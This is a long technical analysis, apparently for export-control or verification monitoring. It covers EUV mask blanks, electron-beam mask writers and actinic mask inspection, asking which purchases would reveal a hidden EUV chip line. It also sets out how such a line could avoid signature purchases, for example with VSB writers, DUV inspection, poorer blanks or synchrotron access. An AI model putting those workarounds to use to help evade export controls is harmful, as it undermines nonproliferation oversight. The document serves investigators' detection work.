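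A factory with that skill could make good scanner mirrors using a process that leaves far too many defects for masks. The scanner focuses an image of the mask on the wafer, so a bump on the mask appears there as a flaw at one spot. The other mirrors are out of focus, so a similar bump on one of them scatters a little light across the whole image.

S&S Tech's slow progress is the best public evidence of how long the remaining step takes. The company had two decades of experience with other blanks, access to Veeco's machines, and a large customer that wanted a second source, but after about six years it has not reached volume production. HK01, in an article mostly about blanks for older scanners, gives three reasons why blank makers are harder to catch up with than mask shops. The most important is that a few Japanese materials firms hold most of the know-how, from synthetic quartz to coating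 equipment and inspection tools. Blank making also requires a long chain of materials processes, every one of which must work, and customers take a long time to test a new supplier's plates.

But S&S Tech has to satisfy Samsung, which loses a lot of money when a mask is bad. The operator of a hidden line could accept worse blanks sooner if it cared more about having chips than about their cost.

The yield lost by accepting mask defects depends on the size of the chip, because a mask defect prints in the same place at every exposure. If the mask holds four copies of a chip, a fatal defect ruins one chip in four. Large AI chips leave room for only one copy. Nvidia's H100, for example, fills about 95 per cent of the largest area that a standard scanner can print at once, so a fatal defect on one mask would ruin every chip. Such chips include spare cores so that faulty ones can be switched off,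 but a mask defect in a core would disable that core on every chip, leaving fewer spares for random faults.

Losses also multiply across layers. Suppose each mask holds four chips and has one defect that the shop could not hide, which ruins one of the four at random. About 56 per cent of chips would escape these defects with two EUV layers (0.75 squared), but only about 6 per cent would with ten (0.75 to the tenth power).

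A hidden line with poor blanks would therefore do best to use EUV for only a few layers, preferably ones with mostly dark masks, where absorber covers more of the defects, and to print the rest with DUV scanners. It could also make smaller chips and join several in one package. It would produce fewer or weaker chips per wafer, but it would not need Hoya or AGC. To shift its patterns so that absorber covers the defects, it would still have to locate them by inspecting the blanks or printing test wafers.

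So whether a hidden line needs bought blanks depends on the kind of line. One that soon began making large chips with many EUV layers on a diverted ASML scanner would almost certainly need blanks from Hoya or AGC, or an existing stock of them. A state programme that had spent years building its own scanner would have had as long to work on blanks, and might never buy any. If the suppliers can account for all their blanks, that is good evidence against the first kind of line but weak evidence against the second.

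### What else blanks are for

EUV blanks have no use in DUV lithography, which needs light to pass through the mask, and they are too expensive to buy as plain coated glass. This makes them about as specific to EUV as an item can be, and more so than the scanner's lasers or vacuum pumps.

Blanks are less specific to chip production, because research uses them too. Toolmakers need them to test mask writers and inspection machines, and laboratories use them to study resists, absorbers and how defects behave. Akiki told Semiconductor Engineering in 2018 that engineering and evaluation blanks, which have looser specifications, made up a high percentage of Hoya's demand. Most chipmakers had not yet started EUV production then, so the share is probably lower today.

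The grade and number of blanks help to separate research from production. A laboratory studying defects may want blanks with many of them, and it can use the same few for months. A production line needs the best grade and orders more whenever it starts a new design. An order from China for a few loosely specified blanks would fit the EUV research already known there, while repeated orders for low-defect blanks would be hard to explain without a scanner that prints chips. However, early trials of a hidden scanner would look like research, because engineers don't need perfect masks to test whether it can print at all.

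How much an order would reveal also depends on the normal level of sales. HK01 states that EUV blanks are under embargo and have never entered mainland China. It cites no source, but if it is right, even one shipment would be an anomaly. Hoya reports growing Chinese demand for DUV blanks, which China's many DUV fabs explain. Customs data that grouped the two types would therefore be useless for detecting EUV blank shipments.

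If a country makes its own blanks, investigators have to look for the equipment and materials its blank factory buys, most of which have other uses. The glass is also used in telescopes, polishing slurry is common throughout the chip industry, and makers of hard-disk heads use ion beam deposition machines. But the tool that searches a blank for buried defects with 13.5-nanometre light has almost no use outside EUV.

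## Electron-beam mask writers: whether EUV masks need the multi-beam kind

An EUV line needs a mask writer to draw patterns on its mask blanks, and only electron beams can draw lines as fine as those on an EUV mask. Mask shops use two kinds of electron-beam writer. Variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writers have been the standard tool for advanced DUV masks for about two decades, so many shops already own one. Multi-beam writers are newer, and only two firms are established makers of them. If EUV masks need a multi-beam writer, a hidden line has to obtain one of a small number of machines. Otherwise, it could use a VSB writer from an ordinary DUV mask shop without ordering a new one.

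### One beam, shot by shot

A VSB writer sends a single electron beam through two openings in turn. Deflectors between them move the image of the first opening across the second, and the overlap sets the size and shape of the spot that reaches the resist. The spot is a rectangle or a triangle, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins*, and the machine builds the pattern from these spots, one shot at a time. After each shot, it steers the beam to the next position and waits for the deflection to settle.

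The write time therefore consists mainly of exposure time and settling time, as Matsumoto, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Beam Mask Writer MBM-1000 and its Application Field*, explain. As a formula,

T ≈ N × (D / J + t)

where N is the number of shots, D is the dose (the electric charge that the resist needs per unit area), J is the current density of the beam and t is the settling time. If the writer goes over the mask in several passes, each pass delivers part of the dose, so the total exposure time stays the same but the settling time repeats.

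Both N and D have grown with each chip generation. Designers add tiny extra shapes to a mask to correct the image on the wafer, and each shape adds shots. Curved edges are especially slow to write because the writer must approximate them with a staircase of small rectangles.

The dose has grown because electrons land at random, and a higher dose reduces the relative variation. At 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²), about 750 electrons hit a square 20 nanometres wide, and the number varies from square to square by about 3.7 per cent. At 100 µC/cm², about 2,500 electrons hit a square that size, and the variation falls to about 2 per cent. Mask shops get smoother edges from "slow" resists, which need more electrons, but each shot takes longer.

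The makers of VSB writers compensated by raising the current density, from 70 amperes per square centimetre in 2006 to 1,200 about a decade later. By 2016 Matsumoto and colleagues, of the Japanese mask-writer maker NuFlare, thought it unrealistic to continue this for another decade. The electron source and the deflection electronics were near their limits, and a stronger beam heats the resist.

### Hundreds of thousands of beams on a fixed grid

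A multi-beam writer splits one wide electron beam into a grid of narrow ones by sending it through a plate full of holes. A chip below the plate has a pair of electrodes for each narrow beam, which can deflect it so that it never reaches the mask. Lenses then shrink the grid by a factor of 200.

The first commercial machine was the MBMW-101 from the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication. Its grid has 512 by 512 beams, or 262,144, each 20 nanometres wide, spread over a square 82 micrometres across, according to Klein and Platzgummer (2016), in *MBMW-101*. The beams are therefore 160 nanometres apart, and the grid has to take 64 positions (8 × 8) to fill the gaps between them. At each position every beam stays on for all, some or none of a fixed time. A partial dose lets the machine place the edge of a line between two grid points. The grid then moves on and repeats the same steps, whether the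 area is empty or crowded. The write time is roughly

T ≈ A × D / I

where A is the area to be covered and I is the total current of all the beams. The number of shapes in the pattern does not appear in the formula.

Each beam in a multi-beam writer has a current density of only 1 ampere per square centimetre, so a spot needs 100 microseconds to receive a dose of 100 µC/cm². A variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writer at 1,200 amperes per square centimetre delivers the same dose in 83 nanoseconds. The multi-beam writer is fast only because it exposes 262,144 spots at once.

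A multi-beam writer takes as long to write a simple mask as a complicated one. Elmar Platzgummer, the chief executive of IMS, told Semiconductor Engineering that multi-beam writing made no sense for masks that a VSB writer could finish in under ten hours. Mask shops seem to give the easier masks to VSB machines. In a 2020 survey, cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative Surveys Report Upbeat Photomask Market Outlook*, the average write time was about 12 hours on multi-beam machines and 8 on VSB machines.

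The table compares the EBM-9500, a late VSB writer from NuFlare, with a multi-beam model from each maker. *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000 for advanced mask making* (Matsumoto, Yamashita and colleagues) gives the parameters of the EBM-9500, and *Recent progress of multi-beam mask writer MBM-3000* (Aibara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) gives most of those of the MBM-3000. The MBM-3000's total current is calculated from the other figures.

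| Writer | Beams | Beam width | Current density (A/cm²) | Total current | Write time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuFlare EBM-9500 (VSB) | 1 | varies by shot | 1,200 | up to 0.7 µA | depends on the pattern |
| IMS MBMW-101 (2016) | 262,144 | 20 nm | up to 1 | up to 1 µA | under 10 hours |
| NuFlare MBM-3000 (2023) | about 500,000 | 12 nm | 3.6 | about 2.6 µA | 10.5 hours at 200 µC/cm² |

Both makers have since brought out newer machines. The latest IMS design has 590,000 beams, according to Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026), in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing*. NuFlare's MBM-4000, which went on sale in 2025, has 500,000 beams and places features to within 1.1 nanometres, according to PR Times' *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026). The makers have mostly used the extra beams and current for finer patterns and slower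 resists, and the time per mask has stayed at around ten hours.

### One mask through both formulas

Suzuki (2021), of the Japanese mask maker DNP, writes in *EUV Mask technology* that the most demanding masks need more than 700 billion shots on a VSB writer. For example, an EUV mask could have 700 billion shots, a resist that needs 100 µC/cm² and a pattern of 100 by 130 millimetres.

The VSB formula also needs a settling time, which a statement by NuFlare makes it possible to estimate. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Inside Photomask Writing*, Hirokazu Yamada of NuFlare said that the company's planned SRM-1000, a VSB writer, would take about 12 hours for 500 billion shots per pass at 75 µC/cm². That is 86 nanoseconds per shot. At 1,200 amperes per square centimetre the exposure takes 62.5 of them, which leaves about 24 for settling and everything else. The example mask would then take

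700 billion × (83 + 24) nanoseconds ≈ 75,000 seconds, or about 21 hours.

For the MBMW-101, the multi-beam formula gives

130 cm² × 100 µC/cm² / 1 µA = 13,000 seconds, or 3.6 hours.

The second result is too low, since IMS itself reports just under ten hours. Part of the gap is probably because fine, isolated features need more than the nominal dose and, since all the beams move together, the spots that need the highest dose determine the exposure time for the whole grid. Stage movements and repeated passes add more time. It is fairer to compare the VSB estimate, which rests on NuFlare's own figure for a whole mask, with the makers' published times for multi-beam machines.

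| Dose (µC/cm²) | VSB writer, 700 billion shots | Multi-beam writer |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 17 hours | under 10 hours (MBMW-101) |
| 100 | 21 hours | under 10 hours (MBMW-101) |
| 200 | 37 hours | 10.5 hours (MBM-3000) |

The last VSB figure could be nearer 45 hours if some of the 24 nanoseconds is extra exposure, which would grow with the dose. Customers also report longer multi-beam times than the makers do. DNP gives about 12 hours. *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* (Peters and Stolberg, 2023) reports that Sang-Hee Lee of Samsung told a conference in 2023 that Samsung's EUV masks took 14 to 18 hours. So for a mask like this one, with a resist of moderate speed, a VSB writer may need only about twice as long as a multi-beam writer, or less.

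The gap is much wider for the newest chips. Trojer and colleagues, who work for IMS, claim that multi-beam writing is more than ten times faster for the EUV masks of the 2-nanometre generation. At that ratio, a mask that takes ten hours on a multi-beam machine would take over a hundred on a VSB writer. The formula gives that result for about 1.9 trillion shots at 200 µC/cm², less than three times DNP's 2021 figure, so the claim is plausible even though IMS sells the multi-beam machines.

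NuFlare, which sells both kinds of writer, has raised its estimate of the shot count above which multi-beam writing is faster. It gave 200 billion shots per pass in 2016 and about 300 billion in early 2017. By September 2017, *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000* (2017) put the threshold at 500 billion. The example mask's shot count exceeds all three estimates.

### Single-beam writers and the first EUV masks

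Early EUV masks must have been made with single-beam writers, because ASML's research partners had EUV machines years before IMS finished its first full multi-beam writer in 2014. It is less clear whether anyone used variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writers, a single-beam type, to make masks for commercial chips.

In 2017, shortly before EUV production started, mask makers said that EUV masks could be written without a multi-beam writer. Jeff Farnsworth, who directed mask technology at Intel's mask shop, told Semiconductor Engineering, "VSB can do it. It's a long write time." VSB, or variable-shaped beam, is the older single-beam method. Intel had bought IMS, a maker of multi-beam writers, the year before and had reason to promote the technology, which makes his statement more credible. Tom Faure of GlobalFoundries called a multi-beam writer "a benefit" for 7-nanometre chips, though not an absolute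 necessity, and expected to need one for 5-nanometre chips.

Faure reasoned from the size of the features. The smallest on a 7-nanometre EUV mask were about 40 nanometres wide. At 5 nanometres they shrank to about 24 nanometres, and the masks also needed tiny extra shapes to help the pattern print, which the 7-nanometre masks did not. Yamada thought that NuFlare's SRM-1000 could "sufficiently cover" the 5-nanometre generation, though he also expected mask shops to use multi-beam writers for some 5-nanometre masks.

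These statements are about what VSB writers could do, and none includes an example of a production EUV mask made with one. The largest chipmakers probably never needed to make one. IMS installed two multi-beam test machines at customers in 2015 and began commercial sales in 2016, two years before chipmakers started commercial EUV production in 2018. Intel and TSMC were early partners of IMS, according to IMS Nanofabrication. Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i* (2024) reports that Glen Scheid, who runs operations at Micron's mask centre, said there was "no doubt" that EUV masks came from multi-beam writers.

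Suzuki's measurements suggest how much less accurate a VSB writer is. On a mask with features 60 nanometres wide, DNP's multi-beam process reduced the variation in width between neighbouring features by over 40 per cent and made the edges smoother. But the multi-beam process also used a slower resist, which must account for some of the improvement. A VSB writer could use that resist too if the shop accepted a longer write.

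Writing more slowly does less to help a VSB writer print the narrowest lines. NuFlare's first multi-beam test machine printed lines 20 nanometres wide with equal spaces between them. Its EBM-9000, an older VSB model, could not, at least with NuFlare's own resist process. An EBM-9000 would have resolution to spare on a 7-nanometre EUV mask but very little to spare on a 5-nanometre one. NuFlare claimed that the SRM-1000 would match the resolution of its multi-beam writer.

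### Slow writing on a small line

In the survey described in *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), 95 per cent of industry experts agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers. They were presumably thinking of commercial mask shops, which have customers waiting and serve fabs with many designs. According to Klein and Platzgummer, the industry wants to write even its most advanced masks in under 24 hours. A hidden line that needs only dozens of masks a year could spend much longer writing each one.

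Suppose the line needs 50 good masks a year. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative (2018), an industry group, 72 per cent of EUV masks were usable. At that rate the line has to write about 70 masks. If each takes 21 hours on a VSB writer, one machine needs about 61 days to write them all. At 37 hours each, it needs 108 days. Even at 100 hours each, the estimate for the newest chips, one machine could finish in about 292 days, although that leaves little time for maintenance.

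The share of usable masks would probably fall as writes got longer, because the beam and the temperature have more time to drift and a fault late in the process wastes several days. But in a 2017 survey, the longest VSB writes for complex masks ranged from 14 to 60 hours, so a 37-hour write on a slow resist would be within known practice, though a 100-hour write would not.

A hidden line can also use masks that a VSB writer handles well, such as those for contact layers, which consist of small separate holes. If the closest holes are 40 nanometres apart on the wafer, they are 160 nanometres apart on the mask, and a pattern of 100 by 130 millimetres has room for about 500 billion of them. If a fifth of those positions hold a hole and each hole takes one shot, the mask needs about 100 billion shots, which take three hours at 100 µC/cm². Shape corrections could raise that to several shots per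 hole and perhaps 12 hours. Contact masks are also mostly dark, so they can be made from poorer blanks.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Will variable-shape e-beam (VSB) photomask writers ever be used to write curvilinear* describes a joint study of a method that cut the number of shots a VSB writer needs for curved patterns on DUV masks to slightly more than a conventional mask needs. The method does not suit EUV masks, which have too many shapes and use slower resists.

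An EUV blank also scatters electrons differently from a DUV blank, because they bounce off the mirror's many layers. The writer has to adjust the dose to compensate, or the lines come out at the wrong width. With NuFlare's older VSB machines, the customer worked out such short-range corrections and supplied them with the pattern. A hidden mask shop would therefore have to write and measure many test masks, which takes skilled people and spare blanks, but it would not need the maker's help.

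A hidden line that makes 7-nanometre chips, or uses EUV only for selected layers, could therefore probably manage with a VSB writer. It might never order a writer for EUV, since a DUV mask shop could already have one. In 2017 NuFlare, the largest supplier of electron-beam mask writers, was already counting on new business from China's growing mask industry. So the absence of multi-beam writer deliveries to a country is weak evidence against such a line. It is better evidence against a line that prints many dense layers of a 3- or 2-nanometre chip, because 50 good masks would keep one VSB writer busy for most of a year, and each write would take longer than the longest in the 2017 survey.

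### What an order for a multi-beam writer is worth

Multi-beam writers also make masks for DUV scanners, especially masks with curved shapes, which improve what older scanners can print but take too long to write on a VSB machine. At the 2024 panel, Scheid said Micron writes some of its most advanced DUV masks this way so that as many layers as possible can stay on DUV. In the survey by Fujimura and Willis, 70 per cent of respondents said curved shapes were useful for the most advanced chips made without EUV.

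A chipmaker that cannot buy EUV scanners has to push its DUV scanners as far as they will go, so it has an even better reason than Micron to want a multi-beam writer. China's leading chipmakers are in that position. Investigators would be most interested in an order from one of them, but it would be weak evidence of undeclared EUV lithography because DUV production would also explain it.

A merchant mask shop, which sells to many customers, can justify buying an MBMW-100 Flex with DUV work alone. If it later wrote some EUV masks on the machine, the order would have looked no different. IMS designed the Flex for less advanced work than its flagship machines do. In November 2024 Tekscend Photomask (2024) announced that it had installed the first one in Dresden, and described it as the first multi-beam writer in Europe. The company said the machine cut the time for complex masks from several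 days to between 7 and 12 hours and could serve uses from advanced DUV to EUV.

Suppose that a DUV mask shop in some country has a 40 per cent chance of ordering a multi-beam writer over several years, and that a secret EUV line would raise the chance to 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. An investigator who put the chance of a secret line at 10 per cent would raise it to about 14 per cent on seeing the order. The percentages are illustrative, but ordinary demand for the machine keeps the ratio low.

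An investigator would learn somewhat more from which model was ordered. An order for an MBM-4000, which NuFlare designed for chips two generations beyond 3 nanometres, would be harder to explain by DUV work than an order for a Flex. The options on the order would help less. A request for software that corrects for electron scattering in an EUV blank would be revealing, but NuFlare decided to make that correction standard in its first multi-beam model, so a buyer doesn't need to request it.

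GII Research's *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Market Research* lists only two makers, IMS and NuFlare. It is only a market listing, but it agrees with the trade press. NuFlare, the more recent entrant, had been the leading maker of VSB writers for years when it started developing its multi-beam machine in 2012, and it expected to reach the market about a year after IMS. JEOL, also a Japanese company, supplies the platform that moves the mask inside IMS's machines.

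Few multi-beam writers are in use. IMS had 50 in the field in June 2023, according to Peters and Stolberg, but that count excludes NuFlare's machines and is more than three years old. In a 2025 survey reported in Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*, 88 per cent of experts expected purchases to rise over the next three years. Trojer and colleagues name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC as leading chipmakers that depend on fast mask writing, and all five have EUV scanners. A first order from a mask shop with no EUV customers would be unusual by comparison, but will become less so as IMS and NuFlare sell more machines for DUV masks.

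## Inspecting EUV masks: what 13.5-nanometre inspection finds and what can replace it

A multi-beam mask writer is weak evidence of a hidden EUV line because DUV mask shops buy the same machine. Those shops have almost no use for an inspection tool that works with 13.5-nanometre light. Engineers call such tools actinic because they use the same wavelength as the scanner. An unexplained order for one would be hard to dismiss as evidence, but the operators of a hidden line might never buy one. Chipmakers began printing commercial chips with EUV before anyone sold an actinic tool for patterned masks, and they checked their masks by other methods.

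Mask makers use 13.5-nanometre (actinic) light for three jobs. Blank inspection searches the bare multilayer for buried defects, patterned-mask inspection checks the whole finished pattern, and review shows how the scanner would print one suspect spot. Each job has its own kind of machine, and an undeclared production line could do without some of these machines more easily than others.

### Blank inspection

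A blank inspector shines EUV light on the multilayer and keeps the reflected beam away from its camera, so a perfect multilayer looks black. A bump or pit scatters a little light to the side. Curved mirrors collect that light, and the defect appears as a bright dot. This technique, called dark-field imaging, is fast because the machine only has to detect a dot, so each camera pixel can cover a large patch of the blank.

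Japanese researchers began work on these tools in 2001 and built two prototypes before Lasertec (2017) released the ABICS E120. The design scans a blank at 26 times magnification in 45 minutes, then switches to 1,200 times, with pixels 10 nanometres wide, to measure the position of each defect. If the same camera is used at both magnifications, each pixel covers about 460 nanometres during the scan, and the pattern area of 104 by 132 millimetres takes about 64 billion pixels.

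The prototype detected a test bump only 1 nanometre high and 33 nanometres wide. In another test, its developers estimated that it would catch 93 per cent of the smallest defects that mattered for the 16-nanometre generation. It misses some defects because the mirror's roughness also scatters light, which makes the signal from a faint defect vary. Wide, shallow bumps are also hard to detect because they scatter light at such small angles that much of it never reaches the camera. Lasertec captured more of that light by illuminating the blank with a wider cone.

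Lasertec began taking orders in December 2024 for a successor, the E320, which scans at 40 times magnification and reviews defects at 1,500 times (Lasertec, 2024). The company designed it for High NA masks, on which smaller phase defects matter. It also records defect positions more accurately, which makes them easier to hide under the absorber.

All EUV blank suppliers had adopted actinic inspection by 2019, so only a line that coats its own blanks has to find their defects itself.

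### Patterned-mask inspection

A finished mask is full of edges that scatter light, so a machine that looks for bright dots cannot check it. Lasertec's ACTIS tools instead record an enlarged image of the reflected light and compare it with a reference. The best account of these tools is a paper by Lasertec's engineers in a trade newsletter whose editorial is Rankin's *Yesterday's impossible creates tomorrow's possibilities* (2023).

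If the mask holds several copies of a chip, an inspection tool can compare one copy with another. The largest AI chips leave room for only one copy, so the tool has to compare the mask with an image it calculates from the design. This comparison is harder to compute but more sensitive, because a calculated image has none of the roughness of a real mask.

The tool also needs much smaller pixels. At 20 nanometres wide, it takes about 34 trillion pixels to cover the pattern area, more than 500 times as many as the blank scan. Lasertec's engineers also needed a wider cone of light, which is measured by numerical aperture (NA). A higher NA resolves finer detail. A standard scanner collects light from the mask at an NA of about 0.08, and Lasertec's simulations showed that an inspection tool would do much better at about 0.28.

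The light source has to be bright, with its light concentrated in a small spot and a narrow cone, but it need not be powerful. Lasertec's source, URASHIMA, fires two infrared lasers at liquid tin in a spinning container. The rotation brings fresh tin to the laser spot and throws splashes back onto the walls for reuse. The glowing plasma measures 90 by 45 micrometres.

URASHIMA's published brightness is 400 watts per square millimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle), and the inspector can use light from a source area multiplied by solid angle of about 0.001 square millimetre steradians. This gives about 0.4 watts of usable EUV light, roughly a thousandth of what a scanner's source supplies. The light must also be steady, and URASHIMA's output varies by about 0.2 per cent. URASHIMA draws 18 kilowatts of electricity and consumes about 4 grams of tin a day. The spinning-tin principle came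 from another company, ISTEQ, so some of the know-how exists outside Lasertec.

Lasertec released the first machine of this kind, the ACTIS A150, in September 2019 (Lasertec 2019). In 2023 it announced the A300, which is for High NA masks but also inspects masks for today's standard scanners (Lasertec 2023; Lasertec, *ACTIS A300 Series*). In tests of a prototype, the contrast of lines 30 nanometres wide was 32 per cent better than on the older model, and the signal from deliberate defects was about 30 per cent stronger.

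In October 2025 Lasertec added the A200HiT, which is for fabs and scans three times as fast as the A150 (Lasertec, 2025). Lasertec claims only that it finds the printable defects that may arise in fabs. The company doesn't give the speed in hours per mask, so it is hard to compare directly with other methods.

### Reviewing one spot at a time

Zeiss's AIMS microscope, which mask shops use to check repairs, reproduces the scanner's blurred image at a much larger size, rather than making the sharpest possible image. The operator takes images at several focus settings, and software measures how much a defect changes the width of nearby lines. Zeiss's engineers used a criterion of 5 per cent for this change in Peters, Perlitz and colleagues' *EUV Mask infrastructure* (2016).

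Review microscopes are too slow to search a mask for unknown defects. TSMC built its own actinic review microscope, which handles more than 80 spots an hour. If each image covered a square 10 micrometres wide, imaging the mask's whole pattern area at 80 images an hour would take nearly 200 years. A review microscope therefore needs a list of suspected defect locations from another tool.

A review microscope can also show whether a flaw needs repair. Before TSMC had its microscope, it judged each potential defect by printing wafers, which took almost three days. ZEISS's *AIMS® EUV 3.0* (2026) reports that Zeiss's latest review microscope has three times the mask throughput of the first generation, and that upgrades double the speed of the older machines. Leading chipmakers were using the new model by October 2026, according to ZEISS (2026).

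### Whether Lasertec still has no rival

KLA, an American company that dominated mask inspection for four decades, came close to building a competing tool. Yamamoto (2013) presented KLA's view that actinic inspection was "a must" for volume production with EUV, citing phase defects, contamination, speed and pellicles. By 2016 the company, then called KLA-Tencor, had defined the design of an actinic tool and tested a prototype xenon light source, and it described the programme as ready for full-scale development (KLA-Tencor, 2016).

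Hutcheson writes in *EUV is changing Fab Economics* that KLA then decided not to build the machine. The reason was probably commercial, since KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, had told investors that uncertainty about the timing of EUV production changed the case for investing. KLA now argues that printing a wafer and inspecting it is more practical, but it has an interest in promoting that method because it also dominates the larger market for wafer inspection. Chipmakers still wanted the actinic tool, and when Hutcheson wrote, Lasertec had orders for ACTIS running into the following year.

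Lasertec still appears to be the only commercial supplier of actinic patterned-mask inspection tools in late 2026. *Lasertec Aktie* (2026), a German investor article from 3 December, calls it the world's only one. The article promotes the share, so it is poor evidence, but its claim fits KLA's decision and product range. KLA's mask-shop tools for EUV patterns are the Teron series, which uses DUV light and also inspects ordinary masks.

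The monopoly is on commercially available machines. TSMC's microscope and KLA's prototypes suggest that others could build their own. A programme that needed only one machine could also accept slow scans and frequent repairs that no commercial customer would tolerate.

### What DUV tools miss

DUV tools inspect EUV masks by reflection and compare images much as ACTIS does, but their images are much less sharp because their wavelength is 14 times as long. Min, Sung and colleagues tested an ACTIS A150 on patterns for memory and logic chips and found its imaging resolution 4.7 times better than that of DUV inspection (*EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography*, 2024).

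The gain is smaller than 14 times because a DUV lens can collect a wider cone of light. If the actinic tool has an NA of 0.28, a gain of 4.7 times implies an NA of about 0.85 for the DUV tool, which is plausible for an inspection lens. Under the best illumination, such a lens can resolve equal lines and spaces down to 57 nanometres wide. The densest lines on a standard EUV mask are 52 nanometres wide, so they appear as a uniform grey.

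A DUV tool can detect many flaws that it cannot resolve, because a missing piece of absorber changes the brightness of the grey image. In 2013, KLA's Teron 630 found nearly all test particles down to about 30 nanometres. Lasertec also sells DUV inspectors, and its comparisons of DUV and EUV tools show where DUV inspection fails.

| Flaw on the mask | DUV tool | Actinic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Buried bump, 200 nm wide and 2 nm high | not visible | clearly visible |
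| Flaw of 32 nm at the edge of a 75 nm line | neither the lines nor the flaw visible | both visible |
| Smallest flaws shown in the absorber | 40 nm, on 7-nanometre masks | under 20 nm, beside 80 nm contact holes |

The buried bump is the most serious case because it is about 50 nanometres wide on the wafer, several times the width of the finest lines. DUV light hardly penetrates the stack, so a DUV tool could detect the bump only where it disturbs the surface, and the signal would be faint. Todoroki and Miyai (2023) conclude in *Actinic patterned mask inspection for EUV lithography* that DUV inspection finds some printable defects but cannot detect phase defects.

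Todoroki and Miyai work for Lasertec and co-wrote the study by Min and colleagues, so most of these measurements come from people with an interest in selling actinic tools. But the limits on resolution and penetration follow from the wavelength, and KLA's engineers reached similar conclusions when they planned their own tool.

Min and colleagues also found that the actinic tool raised fewer false alarms. Each false alarm takes time to review, which is an annoyance for a small line with skilled staff. A missed phase defect is more serious because it can ruin chips.

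### Masks with pellicles

Pellicles block DUV inspection because silicon absorbs 193-nanometre light within about 6 nanometres. A polysilicon membrane 50 nanometres thick transmits roughly one part in 10,000 of that light. Inspection light crosses the membrane twice, which leaves about one part in 100 million. Visible light passes through, but its wavelength is too long to show the defects that matter.

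EUV light passes through the pellicle membrane but heats it, which limits how much light an inspection tool can use. Lasertec therefore designed URASHIMA to light little more than the area that the camera records, since light outside that area would heat the pellicle without improving the image.

Pellicles are optional, so the need for through-pellicle inspection is partly a choice. An operator who wanted to avoid buying an actinic tool could leave pellicles off and keep using DUV tools, but would have to clean and inspect masks more often and would occasionally lose a batch of wafers.

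### Electron beams, test wafers and synchrotrons

Electron-beam inspection has the best resolution of the alternatives but is slow. A single-beam tool reading 100 million pixels a second would take four days to scan the pattern area with 20-nanometre pixels, and 16 days with 10-nanometre pixels. A hundred beams would cut the 16 days to about four hours, and the mask-writer company NuFlare has been developing a multi-beam inspector for EUV masks. Electrons show the absorber in great detail, but they reveal a buried defect only if it disturbs the surface. The fab also has to remove any pellicle before electron-beam inspection.

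Printing test wafers reveals more kinds of defect, because the scanner itself uses 13.5-nanometre light. Every mask defect that matters will affect a wafer, whether it is in the absorber, in the multilayer or on a pellicle.

Finding the defects on the wafer is harder. The industry tries to catch any flaw that changes a line's width by 10 per cent, which is only 1.3 nanometres on a 13-nanometre line. Wafer inspection often compares neighbouring chips, which fails when the mask holds just one chip, because every chip then has the same defect. The fab then has to compare the wafer with the design or with a print from another mask of the same layer. This would be a particular problem for a line printing the largest AI chips.

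Test wafers also take up scanner time. If each check takes one hour, including loading the mask, a small line can qualify 50 new masks by checking each once in a total of 50 hours, less than 1 per cent of a year. Monitoring 50 masks in service with weekly checks would take 2,600 hours a year, or about 30 per cent of the year. This may be why GlobalFoundries' engineers considered the method workable only in the early days.

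Another substitute is a microscope at a synchrotron, a large research facility in which circulating electrons give off intense light, including EUV. The SHARP microscope at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California can imitate a scanner's illumination, as AIMS does. In his report on the AIMS prototype, Perlitz (2015) referred his audience to a talk by Erik Hosler of GlobalFoundries that compared the two instruments for judging defects in blanks. Chip companies were thus studying EUV mask defects on a synchrotron before they could buy an AIMS machine.

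A synchrotron microscope examines one spot at a time, so, like AIMS, it needs another tool to find the spots. Many research groups share a synchrotron, so a plant cannot count on access every day. Still, a state that owned one could study its masks without ordering any inspection equipment, and the work would look like ordinary materials research.

### How the first production lines checked their masks

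Early EUV production lines qualified their masks with a mixture of these methods. According to Peters and colleagues, in October 2016 Zeiss was assembling four AIMS machines, including the prototype, and had not yet delivered any to a customer. Lasertec released its actinic blank inspector in 2017 and a DUV inspector suitable for EUV masks, the MATRICS X8ULTRA, in 2018. Commercial EUV production also started in 2018, but the ACTIS A150 did not appear until September 2019.

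The first production masks therefore went into scanners without a full actinic scan of the pattern. The mask makers could start from blanks that suppliers had inspected with EUV light, scan the patterns with DUV or electron beams, and review doubtful spots with AIMS or on printed wafers. Chipmakers keep their yields secret, so it is hard to know how much they lost to defects that inspection missed. But they sold the chips, which is strong evidence that a line can make 7-nanometre chips without actinic patterned-mask inspection. KLA's 2013 claim that such inspection was "a must" was too strong.

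The old methods also stayed in use well beyond the first generation. Min and colleagues wrote in 2024, five years after the A150, that DUV tools had until then done most EUV mask inspection. KLA sells the Teron SL670e XP for checking masks in fabs that make 5- and 3-nanometre logic chips. But TSMC's engineers credit actinic inspection for the defect-free masks used in its 5- and 3-nanometre production. Both accounts could be right if fabs use actinic tools for the most critical checks and DUV tools for the rest.

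### Which hidden lines would need an actinic tool

A pilot line trying to show that its scanner works needs hardly any of this equipment. It uses few masks, and its engineers examine the printed wafers closely anyway. It could choose simple test patterns with many identical copies, which make mask defects easy to spot. ASML's research partners had EUV machines from 2006, more than a decade before the A150.

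An operator that accepts low yields could probably manage with DUV inspection and test wafers if it had good blanks. The small line in the mask-writer estimate writes about 70 masks a year to get 50 good ones. Inspecting each mask three times with DUV, at five hours per inspection, takes 1,050 hours, or 12 per cent of one machine's year. A DUV mask shop could fit that work into its normal schedule.

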